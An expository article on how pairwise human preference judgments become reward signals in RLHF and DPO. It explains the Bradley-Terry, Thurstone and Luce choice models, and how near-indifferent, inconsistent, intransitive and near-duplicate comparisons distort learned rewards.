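# Near-indifferent, inconsistent and intransitive judgments in human preference data for AI alignment

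## How a human comparison becomes a training signal

Human preference data for training language models consists of judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can define with a formula, such as tone, tact or the right amount of detail. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

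The method treats each recorded choice as a measurement of a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this assumes that the person has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept that the method works tolerably well when one response is clearly better, but they question it for ambiguous and value-laden judgments, where people may answer without having a preference.

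Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe that uses a tin of chickpeas. Response A describes a curry in four lines, without quantities. Response B describes the same curry in ten lines, with quantities. Response C fills a page and adds substitutions, storage advice and a side dish. A human annotator compares two of these responses at a time.

- *Near-indifference*: the annotator finds A and B about equally good and would pick either one about half the time.
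- *Inconsistency*: the annotator picks B over C on Monday and C over B on Thursday, or changes sides when someone rewords the question.
- *Intransitivity*: the annotator picks A over B and B over C because the shorter one will do, yet picks C over A because A leaves out too much, so that no ranking from best to worst fits all three choices.

The standard training pipeline stores a winner and a loser for every comparison, even when judgments are near-indifferent, inconsistent or intransitive. Developers need to decide what the pipeline should record in each of these cases and what model to fit to the record.

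### Where developers still use human comparisons

Automatic checks have replaced some human comparisons as a source of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program supplies the reward, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of the Mellum 2 model chose this method because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

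For many prompts, no program can check which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The book, revised in September 2026, lists preference tuning, instruction tuning and verifiable rewards among the main kinds of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A model's post-training can use several of these. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for example, combined checkable reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

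Safety was an early use of RLHF and is still a natural one, since it often takes judgment to tell a prudent refusal from a merely unhelpful one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes safety alignment, which includes refusing malicious prompts, from domains with objective answers. Personalization, which fits a model to one user or group, depends on preferences by definition. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a production model, describes annotators comparing candidate responses on a five-level scale. Existing reward models supplied a provisional ranking beforehand, so the annotators' answers were not wholly independent of those models.

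Human comparisons are also used to evaluate finished models. On the public site LMArena, now called Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The company says these votes have changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Some labels in training sets now come from AI models instead of people. Lambert notes that the proportion of human to AI labels used for the latest models is not public.

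### From a prompt to a stored pair

The pipeline that later work took as its template is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and gathered comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed a contractor between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. (A ranking cannot contain a cycle. An annotator who would have chosen intransitively among the chickpea recipes, two at a time, has no way to show it here.)

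Each comparison is recorded as a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the record means only that the annotator judged the winner less bad.

The reward model learns from these triplets. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs one real number, the scalar reward $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Higher rewards mean better responses. The scale has no natural zero, because training uses only the differences between scores, and adding the same constant to every score leaves those unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged 0.

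### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

To learn scores from choices, the developers need a rule that connects them. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model. Let $d = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$ be the reward gap between two responses. The annotator then picks the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats", the bar means "given the prompt", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability. A reward gap of zero gives a probability of one half. The reward gap is the natural log odds of the choice, $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the first response. The theory of noisy comparison addresses why choices might follow this curve.

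Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the log loss, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over triplets in $D$. For a single pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is now the winner's score minus the loser's. This loss pushes the two scores apart with strength $\sigma(-d)$.

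| Reward gap d | Probability given to the recorded choice | Log loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The push weakens as the gap between the scores grows, but it never reaches zero or changes direction. Only an opposite label, on this pair or a similar one, can bring the scores back together.

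Once the reward model is ready, the developers train the language model against it. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the language model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. They also keep a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference:

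$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The average is over prompts and the model's own responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

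### The direct route: DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result: for any reward function $r$, a formula gives the language model $\pi_r$ that maximises the penalised objective above. Read backwards, the formula expresses the reward in terms of that model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

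The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it in practice. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another. With the language model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_r$, what remains is a reward gap made entirely of probabilities that the two language models can supply:

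$$d = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The DPO objective is the same log loss with this gap inside it:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma(d)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the winner's log probability by 5 and lowered the loser's by 5, then $d = 0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$, and the implied chance that an annotator picks the winner is 73%. When training starts from the reference model, both ratios equal 1 and the gap is zero for every pair, so DPO initially gives each response a 50% chance of being picked. Each stored label then moves the language model away from that starting point.

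Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, observe that DPO removes the reward model but still converts pairwise choices into a score for each response. DPO therefore loses any information that the triplet or the scalar score loses in ordinary RLHF.

### What the stored pair leaves out

An annotator who is certain that B beats C and one who picks arbitrarily between A and B leave records of the same form, and the loss gives both the same weight. Sometimes developers recorded the strength of preferences but then discarded it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used an interface that let people state how strongly they preferred a response. The team discarded comparisons at the weakest level and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight, with no ties. According to Lambert, the scale had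 eight steps, so there was no midpoint and annotators had to choose one response.

Meta's developers also filtered when they applied DPO to Llama 3, keeping pairs in which the winner was "significantly better or better" and discarding pairs of similar responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite this as common practice and object that it wastes expensive judgments. Filtering prevents near-random choices from being treated as clear wins, but it also discards the information that two responses were about equally good, which a loss that accepts ties could use.

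In principle, the developers could recover the lost probability by collecting enough binary labels for the same pair. If many annotators judge the pair and a share $p$ of them pick the first response, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the true choice probabilities. Pairs that occur more often get more weight.

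A comparison usually has only one label. The MultiPref dataset has four for each of its 10,461 comparisons, but the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per pair to estimate disagreement, but drew on a dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler. With one label, the observed share preferring the chosen response is 100%, even if the annotator was nearly indifferent, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows without limit. The gap is held down indirectly, because the network must score similar pairs in similar ways and developers commonly make only one pass through the data. Random guesses on many similar pairs can then cancel out. But if annotators in doubt lean towards the longer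 response, or the one on the left, these biases add up and the model learns them as preferences.

It is harder to say how common such pairs are. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to score the pairs in several public datasets. In one of them, HelpSteer, the score gaps between paired responses clustered around zero, which suggests that most of its pairs hold responses of similar quality. This evidence is indirect, since a reward model may also give equal scores to responses that a careful reader could easily tell apart.

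Pooling comparisons hides who made them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two populations of voters who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal-sized groups each hold a different ranking. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise comparison 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry fit returns the same order, from a to f. But offering the top three models gives every voter in the second population their favourite, while 40% of the first population get the three they like least.

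Cycles meet a different obstacle, one that more labels cannot remove. Write $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ for the scores of the three chickpea recipes. Whatever the scores are,

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

A scalar reward cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because the three reward differences would all have to be positive, but they must sum to zero. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives this as the reason for replacing the scalar score with a richer representation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that choice probabilities fit some scalar reward if and only if the log odds around every closed loop sum to zero. This condition also rules out some preferences without cycles. If an annotator picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so the odds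 for A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. An annotator who picks A over C only 75% of the time violates the condition, even though their majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third.

When the condition fails, training still produces the scores that fit the data best. Suppose the annotator chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 75% of the time each, and the dataset contains the three pairs equally often. Each recipe then wins as often as the others, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The recipes would get the same scores if the annotator could not tell them apart, even though this annotator has a definite preference in each pair.

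## Choice as a noisy comparison: the models of Thurstone and Luce

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator does not always pick the response with the higher score. Someone who finds the longer chickpea recipe better will sometimes choose the shorter one. Two theories account for such choices. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an option varies from one moment to the next. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce started instead from a rule that choice probabilities should obey. When there are only two options, the theories predict nearly the same choices, and Luce's rule gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model.

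### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they compare the same two lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens or children's drawings more than once. Each time an observer judges a specimen, it evokes an impression of how excellent it is, and this impression fluctuates around a typical value. Thurstone called the standard deviation of these impressions the specimen's discriminal dispersion. It is large for an ambiguous specimen, which strikes the observer very differently on different occasions. In any single comparison, the observer chooses the specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment.

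Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the two impressions. They follow normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $c$. The observer picks option 1 when $U_1 - U_2$ is positive. That difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$, so

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right),$$

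where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correlation is positive if, for example, a generous mood raises the impression of both specimens at once. It is negative if a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all dispersions equal a common value $\sigma$. With uncorrelated impressions the formula becomes

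$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

If the means lie one standard deviation apart, the better option wins 76% of the time.

Thurstone's law needs no physical measurement of the options, so it can apply to recipes as well as to weights. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he concluded that the proportions in his formula measure only how often judgments agree, not how often they are correct, since nothing outside the judgments could make them correct. He also ruled out "equal" as an answer, so his data, like most preference data, came from forced choices.

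Thurstone made the normal curve part of his definition of the scale for a single observer. When each person in a group judges a pair once, he instead assumed the normal curve, and considered the assumption safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". This condition matters for alignment datasets because they usually pool judgments from many people.

Reward models may ignore the fuller formula because preference datasets contain too few comparisons to estimate its unknowns. By Thurstone's count, if each option has its own mean and dispersion and all options share one correlation, an experimenter needs at least five options, each compared with every other many times. That gives ten observed proportions for nine unknowns. A preference dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair does not give even one reliable proportion.

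The fuller formula is practical when questions are easy to repeat. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders, collected several answers, and fitted a mean and a variance for every outcome, assuming independent impressions. Each outcome appeared in many comparisons, whereas a response in a human preference dataset may appear in only one.

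### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom, from his monograph *Individual Choice Behavior*, concerns choices from sets of any size. Write $P_S(x)$ for the probability of choosing $x$ from the set $S$, and let $T$ be a smaller set inside $S$ that contains $x$. The axiom requires

$$P_S(x) = P_S(T)\,P_T(x),$$

where $P_S(T)$ is the probability that the choice from $S$ falls somewhere in $T$. Choosing in two stages must give the same result as choosing in one. For the three chickpea recipes, the chance of picking B out of A, B and C has to equal the chance that the pick is A or B, times the chance of picking B when only A and B are on offer.

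The ratio rule follows in two steps. Take the set $X$ of all the options and give each option the weight $v(x) = P_X(x)$, assuming that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. For any smaller set $S$, the axiom states that $P_X(x) = P_X(S)\,P_S(x)$. Since $P_X(S)$ is the sum of the weights in $S$, dividing by it gives

$$P_S(x) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}.$$

If recipes A, B and C have weights 1, 3 and 2, a reader picks B from A and B 75% of the time and from all three 50% of the time. The odds of choosing B over A are 3 to 1 whether or not C is available. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA).

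For a pair, set $r = \log v$ and the rule becomes

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward gap $d = r(x) - r(y)$. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes no probability, which is why one can add a constant to every reward.

An experimenter who wants to test the axiom itself needs choices from all possible sets, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* points out. With pairs alone, the testable condition is Luce's product rule. For three responses,

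$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C).$$

Taking logarithms turns this into the closed-loop condition that the log odds must meet under any scalar reward. Pairwise data can therefore be used to reject Bradley-Terry, but they are not enough to confirm Luce's full choice axiom.

### How Gumbel noise joins the two theories

Both theories can be written as *random utility models*, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the largest total. In Thurstone's model, the random parts are normally distributed. Luce's rule results if they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(G \le z) = \exp(-e^{-z})$.

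A race between the options shows why Gumbel noise leads to Luce's rule. Suppose each option has an independent random waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate $v(x) = e^{r(x)}$, so that an option with three times the weight has an average wait one third as long. The negative logarithm of the waiting time is $r(x)$ plus a Gumbel draw, which is the option's noisy utility, so the option with the largest utility has the shortest wait. The probability that a given option comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's rule. With two options, the difference between the Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the $\sigma$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

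Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with this result and shows when its converse holds. Choices from pairs do not prove that the noise is Gumbel, because other distributions also have logistic differences. With choices from three options, the Gumbel distribution is the only one that reproduces Luce's rule, provided that the random parts are independent and share one distribution. Papers on RLHF often present Gumbel noise as the assumption behind Bradley-Terry, but a dataset of pairs cannot distinguish it from other noise with logistic differences.

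The exact shape of the curve makes little difference in the middle of the range. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, Thurstone's Case V predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 90%. Yellott also discusses a model with more sharply peaked noise, which predicts 87.5%. The models differ more in the tails. If both proportions are 95%, Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A about once in 360 choices, and Case V about once in 2,000, though accidental clicks alone could hide this difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the curve a "link function" and treats it as a free choice. Each link function encodes an assumption about the noise and leads to its own training loss.

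### Utility and noise are confounded

The size of the noise is a different matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the standard model with a temperature $\tau$ that scales the Gumbel draws, as its account of the RLHF pipeline sets out. The choice probability then depends on

$$d = \frac{u(y_1) - u(y_2)}{\tau},$$

where $u$ is the annotator's utility. Double every utility and double the temperature, and every choice probability stays the same. Choices thus reveal the ratio of the utility difference to the noise and never the two separately.

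A steady annotator with $\tau = 1$ chooses the higher-reward option about 55%, 73% and 95% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2, 1 and 3, respectively. The table compares this annotator with two kinds of careless annotator who share the same utilities. One has three times the noise on every pair. The other clicks at random on half of the pairs and chooses like the steady annotator on the rest.

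| Utility difference | Steady annotator | Three times the noise | Random clicks on half the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 95% | 75% |

A 73% choice rate can result from either a modest difference judged steadily or a large difference judged carelessly, so a small fitted gap is weak evidence that two responses are similar. Very easy pairs distinguish the two careless annotators, as the last row shows. On those pairs, the noisy annotator is nearly always right, while the random clicker is still wrong a quarter of the time.

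The amount of noise can also depend on the response being judged. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described three specimens, A, B and C, whose dispersions grow by half from each to the next. The difference in average excellence between B and C is one and a half times that between A and B. Observers nevertheless pick B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of the time, because C's greater ambiguity offsets the larger difference. A reward model that assumes equal noise would, when fitted to those choices, give the two pairs equal gaps.

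Pooled data add another source of noise, because people disagree with each other. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that recommends dinner recipes, where the random part of a recipe's utility represents a particular person's taste. On that reading, 73% means that 73 people in 100 prefer the recipe, possibly with no doubt at all. The same figure could equally mean that each person is unsure and would choose the recipe 73% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Asking the same person about the same pair again would at least separate personal doubt from disagreement between people.

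The confounding affects how far training moves the language model. At the optimum of the standard pipeline's penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{d/\beta}$, relative to the reference model, where $d$ is the fitted gap between the two responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds by about 400. If careless labels shrink that gap to 1, the factor is about 7. Developers can correct for noise that is the same everywhere by lowering $\beta$. If annotators judge recipes consistently but guess on tax law, no single $\beta$ can correct for the noise, because the fitted gaps shrink only on tax law.

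### Giving each annotator a noise level

One remedy is to estimate the noise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe models that keep a shared reward but give annotator $j$ a parameter for reliability. Writing it as $\kappa_j$, since $\beta$ already stands for the drift penalty,

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa_j\,[\,r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\,]\big).$$

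An annotator with a high $\kappa_j$ follows the shared scores closely, and one with $\kappa_j = 0$ guesses.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge two pairs of responses many times each. On one pair, Ana picks the first response 95% of the time and Ben picks it 73% of the time. On the other, Ana picks it 73% of the time and Ben 58%. Ana's log odds are about 3 and 1, and Ben's are about 1 and 1/3. Ana's are about three times Ben's on both pairs, as they should be if Ben shares her preferences and has three times her noise. If Ana had judged only one of the pairs and Ben only the other, we could not tell from their choices who was noisier.

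The data must therefore record who made each judgment, and each annotator must judge a good number of pairs, ranging from nearly tied to easy. Comparing annotators also requires some link between their judgments, ideally a set of pairs that all of them judge. A reward model provides a weaker link because it scores similar responses similarly, and this helps most if developers assign pairs to annotators at random. The overall scale also has to be fixed, for instance by setting the average $\kappa_j$ to 1. This makes annotators comparable with one another but does not show how noisy the average annotator is.

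Many annotators label too few pairs to give a stable estimate of their individual calibration. *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, a standard statistical remedy that pulls each annotator's estimate towards the group's. The paper argues against the usual pooled loss because it ignores who gave each label and so fits an average rater who may resemble none of the annotators.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also allows negative values of $\kappa_j$, to identify annotators who systematically report the opposite of the shared preference. But reversing the sign of every reward and every $\kappa_j$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and a system trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite of what people wanted. Developers therefore need outside information to determine the correct signs, such as a few pairs with known answers or good reason to trust most of the annotators.

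An annotator may have a low $\kappa_j$ because they are careless or because they have firm but unusual tastes, since the model treats any departure from the shared scores as noise. Retesting can distinguish the two, because an annotator with firm tastes will give the same answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a reliability score for each annotator that combines consistency over time with consistency under changes of framing and order, and suggests giving unreliable annotators less weight in the loss. This limits their influence but does not correct the size of the score gap. If every annotator is as noisy as Ben, a weighted Bradley-Terry loss still fits a gap of 1 where Ana's choices would have given 3.

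A single number per annotator may also be too crude. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and they describe extensions in which $\kappa_j$ varies with the context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the parameter depend on the responses, to discount judgments that a cognitive bias may have distorted. This resembles Thurstone's separate dispersion for each specimen, except that the parameter is predicted from the text instead of estimated from repeated measurements.

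Knowing how noisy each annotator is also helps in planning data collection. One label on a pair carries $\kappa_j^2\,p(1-p)$ of statistical information about the reward gap, where $p$ is the choice probability. On a near-indifferent pair, one label from Ana carries as much information as nine from Ben. Even with steady annotators, distinguishing a true 55% preference from an even split, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 400 independent judgments of the same pair.

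### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of his book. Blavatskyy (2023) gives the famous version, in which a traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus. If a red bus is added that differs only in colour, it should take half of the blue bus's share and none of the car's. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) use two buses and a train, and assume that each option is chosen half the time from any pair. Luce's rule must then give the three options equal weights, so each is chosen a third of the time when all three are available. But a traveller who is really deciding between bus and train would still take the train half the time.

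The same thing happens with responses. Let A and A′ be two versions of the four-line curry recipe that differ by a few words, and let C be the full-page version. Half the readers want something short and half want detail.

| On offer | Luce's rule | What the readers choose |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A 50%, C 50% | A 50%, C 50% |
| A and A′ | 50% each | 50% each |
| A, A′ and C | A 33%, A′ 33%, C 33% | A 25%, A′ 25%, C 50% |

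The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. A reader who is in the mood for a short recipe today likes both A and A′ more, so the random parts of A and A′ should rise and fall together. Thurstone's general formula allows for this through the correlation $c$. When the formula is extended to three options, with $c$ close to 1 for the two short recipes, it gives the right-hand column, which independent Gumbel draws cannot produce.

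Luce's rule does handle duplication when every option is copied the same number of times. Yellott imagines a person offered coffee, tea or milk, and then several identical cups of each. The total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under Luce's rule it does. Among the random utility models he considers, which all have independent noise, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this. But if one option has more copies than the others, Luce's rule wrongly raises the total probability of choosing it.

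Other models reduce the effect. In Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, a person picks the best option with some probability and otherwise follows Luce's rule. If that probability is one half, C is the best recipe, and all three recipes have equal weights in Luce's rule, then C wins 75% of the time against A alone and 67% against A and A′ together. Under Luce's rule alone, if C won 75% of the time against A, adding A′ with the same weight as A would lower C's share to 60%.

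Near-duplicates are normal with language models, since a model asked twice for a recipe will often write much the same one. Xu and colleagues worked out how this affects training. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each query shows two responses of the first kind and one of the second. The 60% divide evenly between the two similar responses, so the three responses receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model that fits these shares with Luce's rule gives the highest score to the response that most people like less.

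The effect grows with the number of responses shown and with how often the model already writes the kind of response the majority prefers. For a simplified setting with two such groups, Xu and colleagues derive how large the majority must be to avoid the reversal. If the model writes the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time, the majority must exceed 60% when annotators choose among three responses, and about 66% when they choose among four. For pairs, the threshold is 50% regardless of how often the model writes that kind.

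They also ran an experiment on a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, favoring an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The reward model predicted about 70% of the test choices when trained on pairs, but less than 50%, worse than guessing, when trained on queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. The size of the drop may not carry over to human data, because the annotators were simulated and the prompt invites near-identical answers, but the direction of the error follows from similar answers splitting the vote.

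Developers can still show several responses at once if they ask for a full ranking and break it into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. In the 60/40 example, each of the majority's two responses then beats the third in 60% of the rankings. Asking only for the favourite and recording it as the winner over each of the others does not work, because the minority's response is the favourite 40% of the time and each majority response only 30%. The minority's response therefore wins about 57% of the recorded pairs against either majority response.

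The issue returns when an AI model offers users several answers to choose from. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies this setting and uses Luce's rule, extended to sets, as one model of the user. The extended rule adds up the weights of all the responses in a set, including copies, so four copies of one answer would beat a single equally good answer 80% of the time, although the extra copies give the user nothing new. In the paper's other user model, each user has a fixed ranking, and the copies make no difference.

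### When similarity distorts pairs

Standard reward learning and DPO avoid the red-bus problem as long as the data consist of pairs, but some other losses do not. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, a method that treats the log probability of a response as its reward, so that the model's output reflects the spread of preferences in the population. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response to another, and there are 10 possible responses of the preferred kind and 100 of the other. Trained on pairwise choices that split 60 to 40, the method makes each preferred response 1.5 times as probable as each of the others. Because the others are ten times as numerous, the preferred kind makes up only 13% of the output. They expect this to create a bias towards long answers, since a long answer can be reworded in many more ways than a short one.

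The Bradley-Terry model can also fail on pairs when some options are similar. Suppose A′ is recipe A with one quantity missing, which makes it slightly worse, and C is a different recipe exactly as good as A′. Under Bradley-Terry, A should beat both equally often. In Thurstone's model, let all dispersions be 1 and let A's mean be 0.2 above the other two. If the reader's impressions of A and C are independent, A beats C 56% of the time. But A and A′ share nearly everything that might sway the reader, and those shared influences cancel out. If the impressions of A and A′ have a correlation of 0.98, A beats A′ 84% of the time.

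No set of scores reproduces these choices, even though they involve no carelessness and no cycle. A′ and C split evenly, so Bradley-Terry must give them the same score and predict that A beats both equally often, but it does not. The pattern also violates strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on choice probabilities that Bradley-Terry always satisfies. A reward model trained on many lightly edited pairs would learn that a missing quantity matters a great deal, when it is merely easy to spot. A model could allow for this by assuming less noise the more alike two responses are. To estimate how much less, developers would need the same responses compared with both near-duplicates and unrelated alternatives.

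## Differences too small to notice, and why indifference is not transitive

A missing quantity in a recipe is easy to spot, but few readers would notice a simmering time of 21 minutes instead of 20, and anyone asked which of those two versions is better would be guessing. In the nineteenth century, psychologists began measuring how small a difference people can detect. Luce later used their idea to explain how a person can be indifferent between each option in a chain and the next, yet clearly prefer one end of the chain to the other.

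### The just-noticeable difference

To measure how small a difference in weight people can feel, an experimenter asks them many times to compare a standard weight with slightly heavier ones. The *psychometric function* is the curve that relates the size of the difference to the share of correct answers. In a forced choice, it starts at 50%, where the weights are equal and people can only guess, and climbs towards 100%. Because the curve rises gradually, the experimenter has to choose a share of correct answers to serve as the threshold for noticing. The usual choice is 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, and the difference that reaches it is the just-noticeable difference, or jnd.

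The Bradley-Terry curve is a psychometric function with the reward gap on its horizontal axis. Setting the probability to 75% gives

$$\sigma(d) = \tfrac{3}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

With a stricter criterion of 90%, the jnd would be ln 9, or 2.20, and with a looser one of 60%, it would be 0.41. A gap below 1.10 can therefore still affect choices, but the annotator picks the better response less than three quarters of the time.

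The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber published the classic measurements in 1834. People who lifted two weights could just tell them apart when one was about a fortieth heavier than the other. When the weights only rested on their hands, they needed a difference of about a thirtieth. The ratio mattered more than the number of grams, so someone who needs an extra 10 grams on 400 grams needs an extra 50 on 2 kilograms. Weber's law states this as $\Delta I = kI$, where $I$ is the intensity of the stimulus, $\Delta I$ the jnd and $k$ a constant for the sense in question. The law holds approximately over a middle range of intensities and fails for very faint stimuli.

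Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale of sensation in 1860 by assuming that every jnd adds the same amount to what a person feels. Climbing from intensity $I_0$ to $I$ in steps of one jnd takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(I/I_0)}{\ln(1+k)}$$

steps. With $k = 1/40$, there are about 28 steps between 400 and 800 grams and another 28 between 800 and 1,600, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

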